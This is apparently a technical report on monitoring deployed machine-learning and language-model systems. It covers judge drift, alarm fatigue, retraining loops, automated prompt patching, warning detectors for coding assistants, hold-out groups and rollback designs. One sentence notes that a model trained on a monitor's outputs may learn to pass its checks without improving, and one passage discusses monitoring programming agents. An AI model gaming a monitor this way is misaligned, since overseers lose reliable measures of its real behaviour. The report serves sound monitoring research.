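Using too few anchors can do more harm than missing a change, because it can lead a team to try to fix a healthy chatbot. Li artificially made the judge much harsher and used only 50 anchors, with one check every 20 answers and a short guard window. The method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR.

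With 200 anchors, the median detection delay was about 500 answers for the new version on HelpSteer2 and 370 for the stricter prompt. Compared with having the expensive judge score every answer, the full set-up costs about 64% as much. A version that costs 21% as much misses most real declines in the system. Both figures cover the judges' fees but not the work of scoring the anchors by hand.

If the judge and the system both get worse, the method reports only that the judge changed, so the team still has to check the system afterwards. The method can also miss changes that cancel out on average. In Zhang and Yang's larger set, Gemma 4 scored weak proposals more strictly and strong ones more leniently, and these changes nearly cancelled out, with an average shift of only 0.11 standard deviations.

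*PromptOps* (2026) describes how even an unchanged judge can agree less with people when users begin to bring different kinds of cases. Old anchors wouldn't reveal this if the judge still scored them correctly. If it scored the new cases too harshly, Li's method would wrongly attribute the low scores to the system. Teams therefore need to add recent, human-scored cases from time to time and then calculate a new starting gap.

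Training a model on a monitor's outputs can also make that monitor less informative, because the model may learn to pass the monitor's checks without improving what those checks were meant to measure.

### Baselines after a version change

A provider's update can also change the system a team is monitoring. Suppose a bank's agent approves the same share of loans after an update but explains its decisions in a different style. A monitor that compares the new explanations with the old ones may raise an alarm even though the decisions are just as sound. It may also miss a real fault, because the old baseline and threshold no longer reflect how much the agent's reasoning normally varies.

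Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend that a bank suspend an agent as soon as its underlying model changes. The bank would then discard the old baseline and recent records, test the agent again, and calculate a new baseline and threshold before using it again. Narayanan and Nagaraj apply the same principle to the software that turns the agent's reasoning into numbers, since updating it changes the measurements even if the agent stays the same. Their simulation didn't include a version change, so it doesn't show how well this procedure works.

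Rebuilding the baseline brings back the danger of accepting a decline as normal. If the new version reasons badly and the bank records its behaviour without review, the monitor will use that bad reasoning as its standard. Narayanan and Nagaraj require people to review at least 10% of the reasoning records in a new baseline and confirm that they are acceptable. For the most important agents, which need at least 500 records, that means reading at least 50 after every version change.

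## How engineering teams respond: retraining and prompt edits

Procedures like these depend on someone investigating each alarm, and engineers often don't have the time. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who maintained machine-learning models for products such as recommendations, advertising and chatbots. Many had set an alarm on every input and every prediction. One engineer at a large company estimated that 90% of alarms needed no immediate action, and could recall only one critical alarm in years.

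### What engineers do with alarms

Engineers took turns being on call for a week or two at a time. At one company, new engineers often panicked during their first two turns, so they now start by shadowing a colleague until they recognise the usual patterns. Some engineers silenced alarms because too many were false, but this could hide a real drop in performance. More experienced engineers preferred to keep the alarms on and decide for themselves which to ignore.

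*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners. Respondents said that alarm thresholds were hard to set and that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue.

Ignoring a false alarm does not harm the model, because the team has in effect followed Deming's rule 1 and left a stable process alone. Alarm fatigue becomes harmful when engineers also ignore alarms caused by real drift.

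One company was working on a model that would filter alarms by how often engineers had acted on alarms of the same type. This could create a loop like the one in predictive policing. If engineers ignored a type of alarm for a few months, the model would stop showing it, and they could no longer act on it. Engineers could check whether any hidden alarms had started to matter by having the system show a small random sample of them.

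Even engineers who investigate an alarm may struggle to tell whether an earlier response caused it. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants in three groups said their system's interventions hid the outcomes they needed to check the model. For example, when a service recommends one article, its engineers can't see how the reader would have responded to another.

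Four groups tracked what their systems did, such as how often the systems intervened, but only one group recorded which version of its decision rules had turned a prediction into an action. Without that record, a team can't check whether a shift in the data began just after it changed the rules. The counts cover only what participants mentioned, so some teams may have kept records they didn't bring up.

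There is little evidence from live systems on how well monitoring works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. It also found that tools had automated much of the detection but that people still did much of the investigation and response.

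### Retraining on a schedule

Many of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed retrained on a schedule instead of waiting for an alarm. The schedules ranged from hourly to every few months, and none of the engineers described a scientific method for choosing the interval. At one company, training took three to four hours, so the team started a new run as soon as the last one finished. Another team retrained daily so that a stale model would never stay in use for more than a day.

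Retraining on a fixed schedule removes one link in the outer loop, because noise in the detector can no longer trigger retraining. The other links remain, since each new model can still change both the outcomes and the detector's readings.

One engineer said that feedback on live predictions always took at least two weeks. If a team with a 14-day delay adjusted its live model's scores every day to cancel the error from 14 days earlier, the adjustments could make the error swing back and forth. By the formula for delayed corrections, the team would avoid this only if the gain, the fraction of that error corrected each day, stayed below about 0.11. Refitting the model on the original records avoids this particular problem because it doesn't add a new correction on top of the old ones.

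When retraining would take too long, engineers often add a rule instead. One team's model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. Relabelling the training data would have taken a lot of work, so an engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. Another team's customer-service chatbot sometimes invented opening hours, so the team blocked any suggested reply that contained a time.

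These rules tend to stay in place. One engineer thought removing them was too risky even after the model had improved, because nobody knew what else might break. A detector that monitors only the final output measures the model and its rules together. If the chatbot learns the correct opening hours, the detector won't detect the improvement, because the rule still blocks every reply that contains a time.

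### How a temporary fault gets into the model

Shankar and colleagues warn that teams may train on corrupted records if they retrain faster than they can check their data. One engineer described an input that had long been missing half its values.

The music-streaming service from the start of this report shows how this can happen. The figures are made up. Of 10,000 subscribers, 1,000 have stopped listening, and 400 of those will cancel. Of the 9,000 who still listen, 450 will cancel. The model correctly gives inactive subscribers a 40% risk of cancelling and active ones a 5% risk.

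Then a database join fails for a random half of the subscribers and fills their listening counts with zeros. The records now show 5,500 inactive subscribers, although 4,500 of them are still listening. The model predicts 2,425 cancellations, but only 850 people cancel. This correctly sets off a drift alarm.

If the team responds by retraining, the new model learns from records in which 625 of the 5,500 apparently inactive subscribers cancelled. It therefore predicts an 11% risk of cancellation for inactive subscribers. While the fault lasts, the new model is better calibrated than the old one, so it would pass a test on recent data.

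When someone repairs the join, the new model gives the 1,000 people who have actually stopped listening a risk of 11% instead of 40%. It predicts 564 cancellations in total, but 850 people cancel. The team then gets a second alarm, in the opposite direction from the first, even though the data are now correct. If the team had repaired the join and left the model alone, the original predictions would have been right.

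When outcomes arrive late, a data fault can affect retraining weeks after it has been repaired. In the public data set that Leest and colleagues used for this example, outcomes were available 37 days after the prediction. Suppose the join fails for one week, and the team retrains weekly on the latest four weeks of records with known outcomes. The faulty week enters the training data more than five weeks after the repair and affects four models in a row. By then, the team may have closed the incident and forgotten about it.

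A team that rolls back to the old model also has to correct or remove the faulty records, because they are still in storage and the next scheduled retraining will otherwise use them.

### Testing a repair before making it

In their 2026 work on counterfactual model testing, Leest and colleagues describe how to estimate a repair's effect before making it. The team starts with older records with sound data and known outcomes. It damages a copy of these records in the same way as the live data, for example by replacing the same share of listening counts with zeros. It then gives more weight to the records that resemble current subscribers.

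Running the live model on the damaged copy estimates how well it is performing now. Running it on the same records without the fault estimates how much a repair would help. Because both tests use stored records, they don't change the live system or the data its detector receives.

The method requires the team to know what kind of shift has occurred, and a wrong assumption can be worse than none. In one experiment, Leest and colleagues estimated a cancellation model's F1 score after a failed join had zeroed half of the activity records. Treating the shift as a real change in behaviour gave an error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that performance hadn't changed. Treating it as a recording fault gave an error of 0.05. When subscribers really had become less active, treating the shift as a change in behaviour gave an error of 0.01, compared with 0.41 for treating it as a recording fault.

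Combining the two kinds of change worked better. On 12 benchmark data sets with missing values, estimates of how much a repair would raise the F1 score were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points when assuming that repairs would have no effect.

Leest and colleagues also followed the cancellation model through 12 weeks of real data, to which they had added five faults. In week 6, the most visible fault was a join that failed to supply profiles for a large share of subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a change in how the system recorded payment methods would have helped most.

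In week 12, restoring up-to-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score. The model would have raised fewer unneeded warnings but missed more of the people who cancelled. A correct repair can therefore set off the next drift alarm if the team monitors a score that the repair lowers.

The method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of subscribers who cancelled nearly doubled. It can reproduce a change in who the subscribers are, but it assumes that similar subscribers behave as they did before. Leest and colleagues also simulated all the faults. They didn't test retraining, so their results can help a team choose between repairs but don't show when retraining would be better.

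### Prompt tests that fail by chance

Prompt edits are quicker than retraining, so a team can respond to far more alarms. Chaitanya and Gundakaram evaluated PRISM, Yellow.ai's daily routine for testing and patching prompts, on 35 customer-service chatbots over three weeks. The chatbots had between 12 and 147 tests each, with an average of 52. Each test has a scripted conversation, made-up replies from any outside software the chatbot calls, and a list of things the chatbot must do, such as checking a customer's product before asking why they want to cancel.

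PRISM reruns all the tests after each patch. It keeps making changes until every test passes or it reaches a limit, normally ten rounds. An operator reviews the result only after that.

Of the 735 daily runs, 728 had no failures. The other seven counted as drift, and each time PRISM produced a prompt that passed within a day. Chaitanya and Gundakaram describe this as 99% production reliability, but the figure comes from simulated conversations.

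The study doesn't report rerunning the failed tests with the old prompt, and some of the failures might have disappeared without a patch. It also had no unpatched chatbots for comparison, so the results don't show whether the patches prevented later failures or caused them.

All seven alarms came from four chatbots, so three of the alarms concerned a chatbot that had already had one. If every chatbot were equally likely to set off an alarm, the chance of seven alarms falling on four or fewer of them would be under 1%. Complicated chatbots have more tests to fail, which may partly explain the pattern. But the same pattern would be expected if some patches led to the next failure, and the published counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

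Chaitanya and Gundakaram list sampling variation as a cause of drift. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can pass a test one day and fail it the next. In statistical process control, this is called common-cause variation, and rewriting the prompt in response to it is called tampering.

A large set of tests makes this kind of false alarm very likely. Suppose a team has 200 tests, each of which passes 98% of the time, and the system doesn't change. About four tests fail on an average day. If the results are independent, at least one test that passed the day before will fail on 98% of days.

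| Chance that each test passes | Days with a new failure, 50 tests | Days with a new failure, 200 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 63% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 18% |
| 99.99% | 0.5% | 2% |

PRISM's tests must have been much more stable than 98%. If each of the seven bad runs contained a single failure, only about one in 5,500 test results failed. One likely reason is that the daily simulations used a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most likely words.

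Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee repeatable results. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) had three language models attempt the same programming tasks twice at that setting. Depending on the model, the outcome changed on roughly 12% to 20% of the tasks. The tasks took dozens of steps, so small differences had more opportunity to grow than they would in a short customer-service conversation.

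For the team with 200 tests, a patch made after a chance failure will usually appear to work, because a harmless patch leaves the failed test with the same 98% chance of passing as before. The team's records will then show a problem, a fix and a passing test, although nothing needed fixing.

Requiring every test to pass makes the problem worse. A sound prompt passes all 200 tests in only 1.8% of runs, so it would need 57 attempts on average. A system that stopped after ten rounds would reach a perfect score about one time in six, and would keep rewriting a prompt that was already good enough.

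This may partly explain why PRISM needed an average of 21 rounds to prepare prompts with more than 60 tests, compared with 4 for those with fewer than 30. Its repair rounds used a temperature of 0.3, which deliberately adds randomness to expose fragile prompts. Larger sets of tests also come from more complicated chatbots, so chance can't be the whole explanation.

Running each failed test again takes much less work than patching. If the team counted only tests that failed three times in a row, the daily chance of a false alarm would fall from 98% to about 0.2%. But the team would take longer to notice a real problem that made a test fail only half the time, since that test would fail three times in a row on one day in eight.

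### When a patch breaks something else

A patch can also cause real failures. The model receives the whole prompt in every conversation, so an instruction written for one situation can affect others. Suppose a chatbot asks customers why they want a refund before checking whether they are eligible, and an engineer adds "Always check eligibility first" to the prompt. The chatbot may then start an eligibility check when a customer only wants to know the opening hours.

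PRISM's first version rewrote the entire prompt after each failure. This often fixed the failing tests but broke others, so the prompt oscillated. Chaitanya and Gundakaram then limited each repair to the sections that seemed responsible, which usually meant changing 20 to 50 lines. They say that performance then improved steadily in most cases but don't give the share of patches that broke another test.

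The share of other tests that a patch breaks matters more as the number of tests grows. Suppose each patch has a 0.5% chance of breaking any other test. With 50 tests, it breaks 0.25 others on average, and if each of those needs its own patch, one original failure leads to about 1.3 patches in total. With 200 tests, each patch breaks one other test on average, so $m$, the average number of further alarms per response, reaches 1 and the chain no longer dies out reliably.

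Running all the tests before release catches many of these failures, but only in situations the tests cover. PRISM's operators said its automatically generated tests covered 91% of the scenarios they would have written themselves. A patch could still break something in the remaining 9%, or in a conversation that the operators hadn't thought of and the software hadn't generated a test for.

Liu and colleagues measured a similar effect in programming agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps. They compared agents working alone with agents that received advice from a second, stronger model. In one version, the adviser studied a finished attempt and wrote a new plan for another try. In another, it gave advice every five steps. The team's own system, LivePlan, consulted the adviser only when fixed rules detected a sign of trouble, such as the agent repeating the same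 action.

The table compares each version with the agents working alone. The three numbers are for agents based on DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiniMax-M2.5.

| Type of advice | Solved tasks lost | Unsolved tasks gained |
|---|---|---|
| New plan after a finished attempt | 26, 12, 22 | 19, 28, 16 |
| Advice every five steps | 16, 11, 17 | 35, 42, 22 |
| Advice when a rule detects trouble | 2, 2, 7 | 33, 38, 21 |

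Giving advice only after a sign of trouble kept nearly all the gains of regular advice and avoided most of the losses. Success rates on repeated runs suggest that each agent would have lost about 13 to 16 solved tasks by trying again without advice, so the advice should not be blamed for every loss. The losses with advice every five steps are close to that range, and many of them could be due to chance. LivePlan's losses are well below it, perhaps because its advice also helped some attempts succeed that would otherwise have failed.

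The evidence against new plans is stronger. On tasks where the agent alone had got the same result twice, a new plan lowered the success rate from 19.8% to 16.7% for DeepSeek and from 53.0% to 50.0% for MiniMax, but raised it from 8.9% to 11.7% for Gemini. In one case, the new plan directed the agent to a file that didn't exist.

Advice to an agent affects only that task, while a bad prompt patch affects every later conversation until someone removes it. These figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often prompt patches cause failures, but they do support the same two precautions: waiting for evidence of a problem and changing as little as possible.

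### Retraining the alarm from user feedback

A team can also respond to false alarms by changing the detector. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector for programming assistants that tend to forget a user's instructions or repeat old mistakes during long sessions. It compares each user request with anchors, which are short example sentences describing good and bad habits. One bad habit is assuming, without checking the live site, that new software works. If a request resembles the bad examples much more than the good ones, the detector adds a warning to the assistant's instructions.

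Users can label each warning as correct or false, and the detector then adjusts its anchors. A false warning multiplies the weight of the responsible anchor by 0.7, while a correct one multiplies it by 1.1. An anchor's warnings therefore have to be correct about 79% of the time for it to keep its weight. The detector also adds the labelled requests as new anchors, so if a user impatiently dismisses a correct warning, the detector will treat a bad habit as good.

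An evaluation gate should stop most changes that make the detector clearly worse. Before the new anchors go live, the software compares them with the old ones on 100 test requests, half good and half bad, and accepts them only if the AUC rises by more than 0.005.

The gate is less strict than it sounds. The AUC is based on 2,500 pairs of one good and one bad request, and a change can pass by ranking just 13 more pairs correctly. The gate also uses the same 100 requests every time, so after many updates, some changes will pass because they happen to suit those requests. Testing on fresh examples would help. Asking users about requests that didn't trigger a warning would also help, because the current labels can't be used to find what the detector missed.

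The detector's AUC was 0.83 on separate data from real sessions, which another language model had labelled. Wang also tested the warnings on six language models. The warnings made the models significantly less likely to invent facts or past agreements but had no significant overall effect on three other measures.

Results on one of these, refusing destructive commands, got slightly worse. Wang suggests that the warning may have put the idea in the model's context by describing the bad behaviour. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if Wang is right, this is a very short feedback loop in which warning about a mistake makes it more likely.

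Wang also found that the detector raised false alarms because it treated automatic messages from the software around the assistant, including the output of other monitors, as user requests. Filtering out these messages removed an estimated 80% of false alarms in Wang's own sessions.

### Alarms for broken assumptions

Teams can also reduce false alarms by monitoring only what a system depends on. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to skills, which are written procedures that an AI agent can reuse, for example to set up a web server. A skill can stop working when a web address, a software package or a login method changes.

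SkillGuard uses pattern matching and a language model to find the assumptions in a skill and decide which ones the skill depends on. For example, a procedure that installs version 2 of a package depends on that version, but nothing depends on a comment that the author once used version 2. SkillGuard checks only the assumptions the skill depends on and raises an alarm when one no longer holds.

Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 599 cases in which nothing relevant had changed. Of these, 250 had a harmless change to a value, 300 had only a formatting change, and 49 had no change. SkillGuard raised no false alarms, while a simpler method that checked every value raised them in 40% of cases. But SkillGuard found only 76% of the real changes, even with the best language model.

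It was less precise outside the prepared tests. When Fan and colleagues used it to look for current problems in 49 real skills, 86% of its reports were correct by a conservative count. Even the perfect score on the prepared cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.6%, which could mean six false alarms a day for a company that checked 1,000 skills daily.

A language model fixed 78% of outdated skills in one attempt when told which assumption had failed, compared with 10% when told only that the skill was out of date. For simple replacements, a repair passed if the new value appeared in the skill's text and the old one was gone. This check doesn't run the skill, so a repair that broke another step could still pass.

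SkillGuard is also less prone to feedback than daily prompt tests. Its alarms depend on facts outside the agent, such as whether a web address still works, and editing a skill doesn't change those facts. A repair can still set off another alarm if it introduces a new mistake. PRISM measures the behaviour of the prompt it has just edited, so even a correct patch can change the next day's test results.

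## Designs that keep a response from triggering the next alarm

Unlike SkillGuard, a monitor for the sepsis model has no outside facts to check against, because the ward treats patients according to their scores. The hospital can create an independent reference by treating some patients without using their scores.

### Hold-out groups

A hold-out group is a random sample of cases in which nobody acts on the model's output, so the model can't affect their outcomes. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version in which patients in the group get no score and clinicians treat them as they would without the model. Developers then train the next model on this group alone.

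A hold-out group can also help explain an alarm. Suppose the hospital holds out 80 of its 800 monthly patients and calculates their scores later, without showing the scores to the ward. If the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.78 for the other patients but close to 1.00 in the hold-out group, the warnings are preventing collapses and the model needs no correction. If the ratio is 0.78 in both groups, patients have become less likely to collapse and the model should be recalibrated.

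With only 10 expected collapses a month, the hold-out ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.32, compared with 0.10 for the whole ward. The team would need a year of hold-out data to bring it down to a similar level, about 0.09.

Patients who were scored but not treated can't replace a hold-out group when the team retrains. Suppose 100 patients have the same readings and an average risk of 50%, and doctors treat the half who look worse. If 30% of the untreated half collapse, a model trained on that half will learn a 30% risk for everyone with those readings. Removing records that alerts may have contaminated causes a similar problem, because it also changes which patients the model learns from.

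### How large the group should be

A larger hold-out group gives a better new model, but more patients go without a score. Let $N$ be the number of patients between one update and the next, and $n$ the number held out. If $c_0$ is the average cost per patient without a score and $c(n)$ the average cost with a score trained on $n$ patients, the total cost is

$$c_0\,n + c(n)\,(N-n).$$

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, there is a single best number of patients to leave without a score. This number minimizes the total loss, which can mean the number of bad outcomes. The average loss per patient without a score must not depend on how many patients go without one. More training data must always improve the score, each extra patient must improve it less than the last, and a score trained on enough patients must be better than none.

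For many simple models, $c(n)$ is roughly $c_\infty + a/n$, where $c_\infty$ is the cost with unlimited training data and $a$ measures how much a small training set hurts. Setting the derivative of the total to zero then gives

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{aN}{c_0 - c_\infty}}.$$

A health system with four times as many patients needs a hold-out group only twice as large. A large system could therefore hold out a tiny share of its patients, while a single hospital would have to hold out a much larger share.

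The paper's worked example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has risks of its own, so doctors use a score to decide who should take it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, or 400,000 pregnancies per model. They estimate the best hold-out size at 10,271 pregnancies, about 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438.

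A second method, which assumes less about how the model improves with more data, gave a group size of 13,313. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases barely changed (8,164 compared with 8,172), so the exact size matters little near the optimum. Making the group too small is usually worse than making it too large. The original patient data weren't public, so the researchers estimated the effect of training size from synthetic records.

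They also compare strategies as the population grows. If the team never updates the model, or retrains it on patients whose treatment it influenced, the total harm from inaccurate scores grows in proportion to the population size $N$. With a hold-out group and more frequent updates in larger populations, it can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$. Eight times as many patients would then mean four times the harm instead of eight. The proof assumes that drift is gradual and that the harm from a score is proportional to its squared error. The evidence so far comes only from theory and simulation.

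### What withholding a warning costs

The published figures for pre-eclampsia imply that the 10,271 women without a score would have roughly 17 to 32 more cases than if they had one. This is a range because the paper gives two rates for women without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%. Across all 400,000 pregnancies, the scores would prevent about 600 to 1,200 cases.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to use a hold-out group, because missing scores can harm only the few patients in the group, while a biased update gives everyone worse scores. But this argument is based on total harm across patients, and the women without a score bear the risk for the others. The researchers acknowledge that if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, a hospital can't use a hold-out group and must accept a less accurate model. They consider hold-outs easier to justify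 for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care often works well and a missed case isn't life-threatening.

On the sepsis ward, treatment guided by the score halves the risk of collapse for 100 patients a month, and holding out a tenth of them would cause two or three extra collapses a month. If the warnings prevented hardly any collapses, a hold-out group would do little harm, but it would also be less necessary because treatment would barely change the outcomes. The more the warnings change outcomes, the more a hold-out group is needed and the harder it often is to justify.

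The hold-out group can also lose its independence if clinicians learn which readings produce high scores and apply the same reasoning to patients without scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having separate clinicians treat the hold-out patients where ethically appropriate. The hospital would then have to make sure differences between the clinicians didn't distort the comparison.

### Choosing what to monitor

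A team without a hold-out group can try to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to do this for a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. The model predicts each patient's risk with and without an early follow-up appointment, and the clinician decides whether the patient gets one.

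Because the appointments change the outcomes, counting the model's correct predictions gives a biased estimate of its accuracy. The monitor can correct for this by weighting each outcome. If only one in ten patients of a certain type goes without an appointment, that patient's outcome counts ten times when the monitor estimates what would happen if no patients of that type had appointments.

Weighting requires two assumptions. Positivity means that every type of patient has some chance of receiving either treatment. Conditional exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded information, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared under either option. If a doctor acts on something that isn't in the records, such as how frail a patient looks, the second assumption fails.

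Feng and colleagues compare three monitoring criteria, each with data from ordinary care or from randomised treatment:

| What the monitor checks | Needed in ordinary care | Needed with randomised treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of high-risk and low-risk predictions | Both assumptions, plus an initial study of who gets which treatment | Positivity |
| The same accuracy within chosen groups of patients | Both assumptions, plus the initial study | Positivity |
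| Whether predicted risks are too extreme for any group | Conditional exchangeability | Neither assumption |

The check for extreme predictions compares each patient's predicted risk under the treatment they received with what happened to them, so it needs no weights. Its alarms are harder to interpret because they may come from a very small group or from a model that was poorly calibrated from the start.

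In simulations of 12 kinds of sudden change, the true risk rose for some or all patients after the 500th patient. Among the methods that adjusted for treatment, the check for extreme predictions consistently detected these changes best. Its advantage tended to be greater when the change was small or affected few patients.

A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change when risk rose for everyone, but partly because treatment had already made the model look worse before the change. In some other cases, it was among the slowest.

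Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected outcomes under the treatment that patients seldom received in ordinary care, because more of them now received it, but slowed detection when the change affected outcomes under the more common treatment. For the check on extreme predictions, data from randomised treatment and ordinary care gave similar results, so Feng and colleagues consider ordinary care a reasonable choice for this model. A hospital could then avoid the ethical drawbacks of randomising, as long as its records contain the reasons for treatment.

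### Monitoring only untreated patients

Weighting untreated patients works badly when clinicians follow a model closely. If clinicians treat 99% of high-risk patients, each untreated one has to represent 100 people. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a monitor can sometimes use untreated patients without weighting them.

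The method checks calibration separately at each level of predicted risk. Among untreated patients with a score of 30%, for example, it checks whether the share with a bad outcome has changed. Untreated patients have lower scores on average, but this doesn't matter because the monitor compares patients only with others who have similar scores.

Monitoring only untreated patients is valid under either of two assumptions. The first is conditional exchangeability, which means that treated and untreated patients with the same score, and the same values of any other recorded factors the monitor includes, would have the same risk without treatment. The second is that the bias in who goes untreated stays constant. Suppose doctors treat the sickest patients among those with a score of 30%, so only 20% of the untreated ones have a bad outcome. The monitor then underestimates the untreated risk for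 all patients with that score. But if the figure later rises to 28% and the bias hasn't changed, the untreated risk for all of them has also risen by eight percentage points.

This second assumption would fail if doctors became better at spotting sick patients, or if they relied more on the model and less on their own judgement. The monitor could then report a change in risk when only which patients doctors treated had changed.

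Feng and colleagues use a form of CUSUM and recalculate its alarm limit as data arrive. Their software simulates many sets of outcomes for the patients observed so far, assuming that nothing has changed. It then sets the limit so that only a chosen share of these simulations would have raised an alarm by that point. The recalculated limit accounts for changes in the mix of untreated patients and for uncertainty about how well the model performed at the start.

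In simulations, greater trust in the model generally delayed detection, because fewer high-risk patients went untreated. With high trust, a method based on weights detected nothing, even though the researchers gave it the exact probability of treatment for every patient. The researchers' own method still detected some changes. But if a ward treated every patient above an alert threshold, this method would have no untreated patients to monitor above it, where the scores matter most.

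The method can also keep monitoring while the model changes, because it checks the calibration of whichever model is in use, so replacing one well-calibrated model with another shouldn't set off an alarm. To test this, Feng and colleagues kept retraining two types of model on simulated patients whose risks never changed. False alarms stayed at the intended 10% when the monitor measured changes in the risk itself. They were more frequent, but didn't exceed 20%, when it used log odds, which stretch out differences between very low or very high risks.

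Retraining also delayed some real alarms. After a small shift in risk, a continually retrained model recovered quickly, and the alarm often came much later than it would have without retraining. After a large shift, the model recovered too slowly to change the alarm's timing much. A late alarm could therefore mean that retraining was working rather than that the monitor had failed.

The researchers also applied the monitor to records of 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea after surgery. With a fixed model, monitoring began in December 2019 and the monitor raised an alarm in late 2020. With continual retraining, monitoring began in October 2020, the monitor raised no alarm, and the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. The monitoring periods differed, so retraining may not explain the missing alarm. Both AUC values are low, and the hospital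 had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so the fixed model's alarm could have had several causes.

### Testing a new model before adopting it

A monitor can give a correct alarm and the response can still be a mistake. Sadeghian and colleagues designed a system called RAR, for Retrain-Alert-Rollback, that tests both the need for retraining and the model that results. It retrains only if it passes three gates:

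1. A detector has flagged drift.
2. True outcomes are available for at least 70% of the cases in the training window.
3. The live model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points from its level before the drift.

The earlier accuracy comes from a window that ends 200 cases before the estimated start of the drift, because detectors flag drift late and a later window would include some of it. If the detector has flagged drift but another gate fails, RAR keeps the current model and alerts a person.

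Before it replaces the old model, a new model then has to pass a canary release, in which it handles one live case in five until 300 of its predictions have known outcomes. It then handles every case until 600 more outcomes are known, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison.

RAR rolls back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives corrupted inputs. To become permanent, the new model must also pass a final comparison on cases where only one of the two models was right. If there are 100 such cases, the new model must be right in at least 55. A model that is no better than the old one would pass about one time in six.

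Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on eight real data streams and five that they made by adding drift or corruption to real data. They compared it with six alternatives:

- never responding
- retraining every 2,700 cases
- retraining after every drift alarm
- sending alerts without ever retraining
- retraining after every drift alarm, with a canary release
- retraining after a drift alarm only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost

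Each system's score was its number of correct predictions minus the cost of its responses. The cost ratio is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of one wrong prediction.

The results didn't support the researchers' prediction that RAR would never be meaningfully worse than the simpler systems and would sometimes be much better. At a cost ratio of 1, either retraining on schedule or retraining after every alarm had the best average score on each stream, though it only tied for best on one where no retraining was needed. RAR beat retraining after every alarm on only three of the 13 streams. It ranked in the middle overall, and its rank didn't differ significantly from any other system's.

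RAR did better when each retraining counted as many wrong predictions. On four streams, there was a range in which it beat all three of never responding, scheduled retraining and retraining after every alarm. That range started at about 41 to 237 wrong predictions per retraining, depending on the stream, and above roughly 960 to 1,980, never responding was better. The system that weighed costs did better against RAR than those three strategies, beating it on 10 streams at cost ratios of 1 and 10, though RAR led on five at a ratio of 100.

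RAR's gates prevented many early retrainings. The table compares RAR with retraining after every alarm on the five modified streams. The last column gives the difference in score per 1,000 cases at a cost ratio of 1.

| Change added to the stream | Earlier retrainings, after every alarm | Earlier retrainings, RAR | RAR's score compared with retraining after every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt drift | 17 | 2 | −27 |
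| Gradual drift | 158 | 36 | −48 |
| Recurring drift | 3 | 1 | −17 |
| Corrupted inputs | 42 | 13 | −42 |
| Corruption, then drift | 17 | 2 | +5 |

RAR retrained between one eighth and one third as often before the added change began. Some of the retrainings it avoided were needed, because the original data already contained some drift. This may partly explain why RAR scored lower on four of the five streams. It also trained on fewer cases, because it started as soon as 70% of the outcomes had arrived.

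At a cost ratio of 1, the canary also lowered RAR's score on 11 of 13 streams, raised it on one and made no difference on the other. Without the canary there were no rollbacks, which can happen only during a canary release. On the forest data, RAR with the canary retrained about 61 times, compared with 99 without it, and made about 25 fewer correct predictions per 1,000 cases. The canary rejected many new models that would have done well, because a few hundred cases often don't represent the next 10,000.

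Time is another constraint on RAR. When outcomes arrive 800 cases late, RAR needs about 6,400 cases to detect drift, collect outcomes, retrain and complete both canary stages. On the electricity data, the detector flagged a change about every 1,700 cases, so the next alarm usually came before RAR had finished responding to the previous one. But on insect data with abrupt changes at least 25,000 cases apart, RAR beat retraining after every alarm.

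The tests used recorded data in which every wrong prediction counted equally. A hospital might accept lower average accuracy to avoid releasing one dangerous model, but the canary would have to measure patient outcomes. In the sepsis example, the first retraining raises collapses from 25 to 37.5 per 100 patients but leaves the mean squared error at exactly 0.250. A canary that compared prediction errors would show no difference, while one that randomly assigned patients to the two models and compared collapses would show fewer with the original.

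### Waiting after a response

RAR waits briefly after installing a model, and the detector then builds a new reference from the new model's errors. In general, the wait should last until the monitored figures reflect only the new model. On the sepsis ward, the first full month after the change is enough. A lender that learns about defaults after six months would wait six months for the first relevant outcomes and longer for enough of them.

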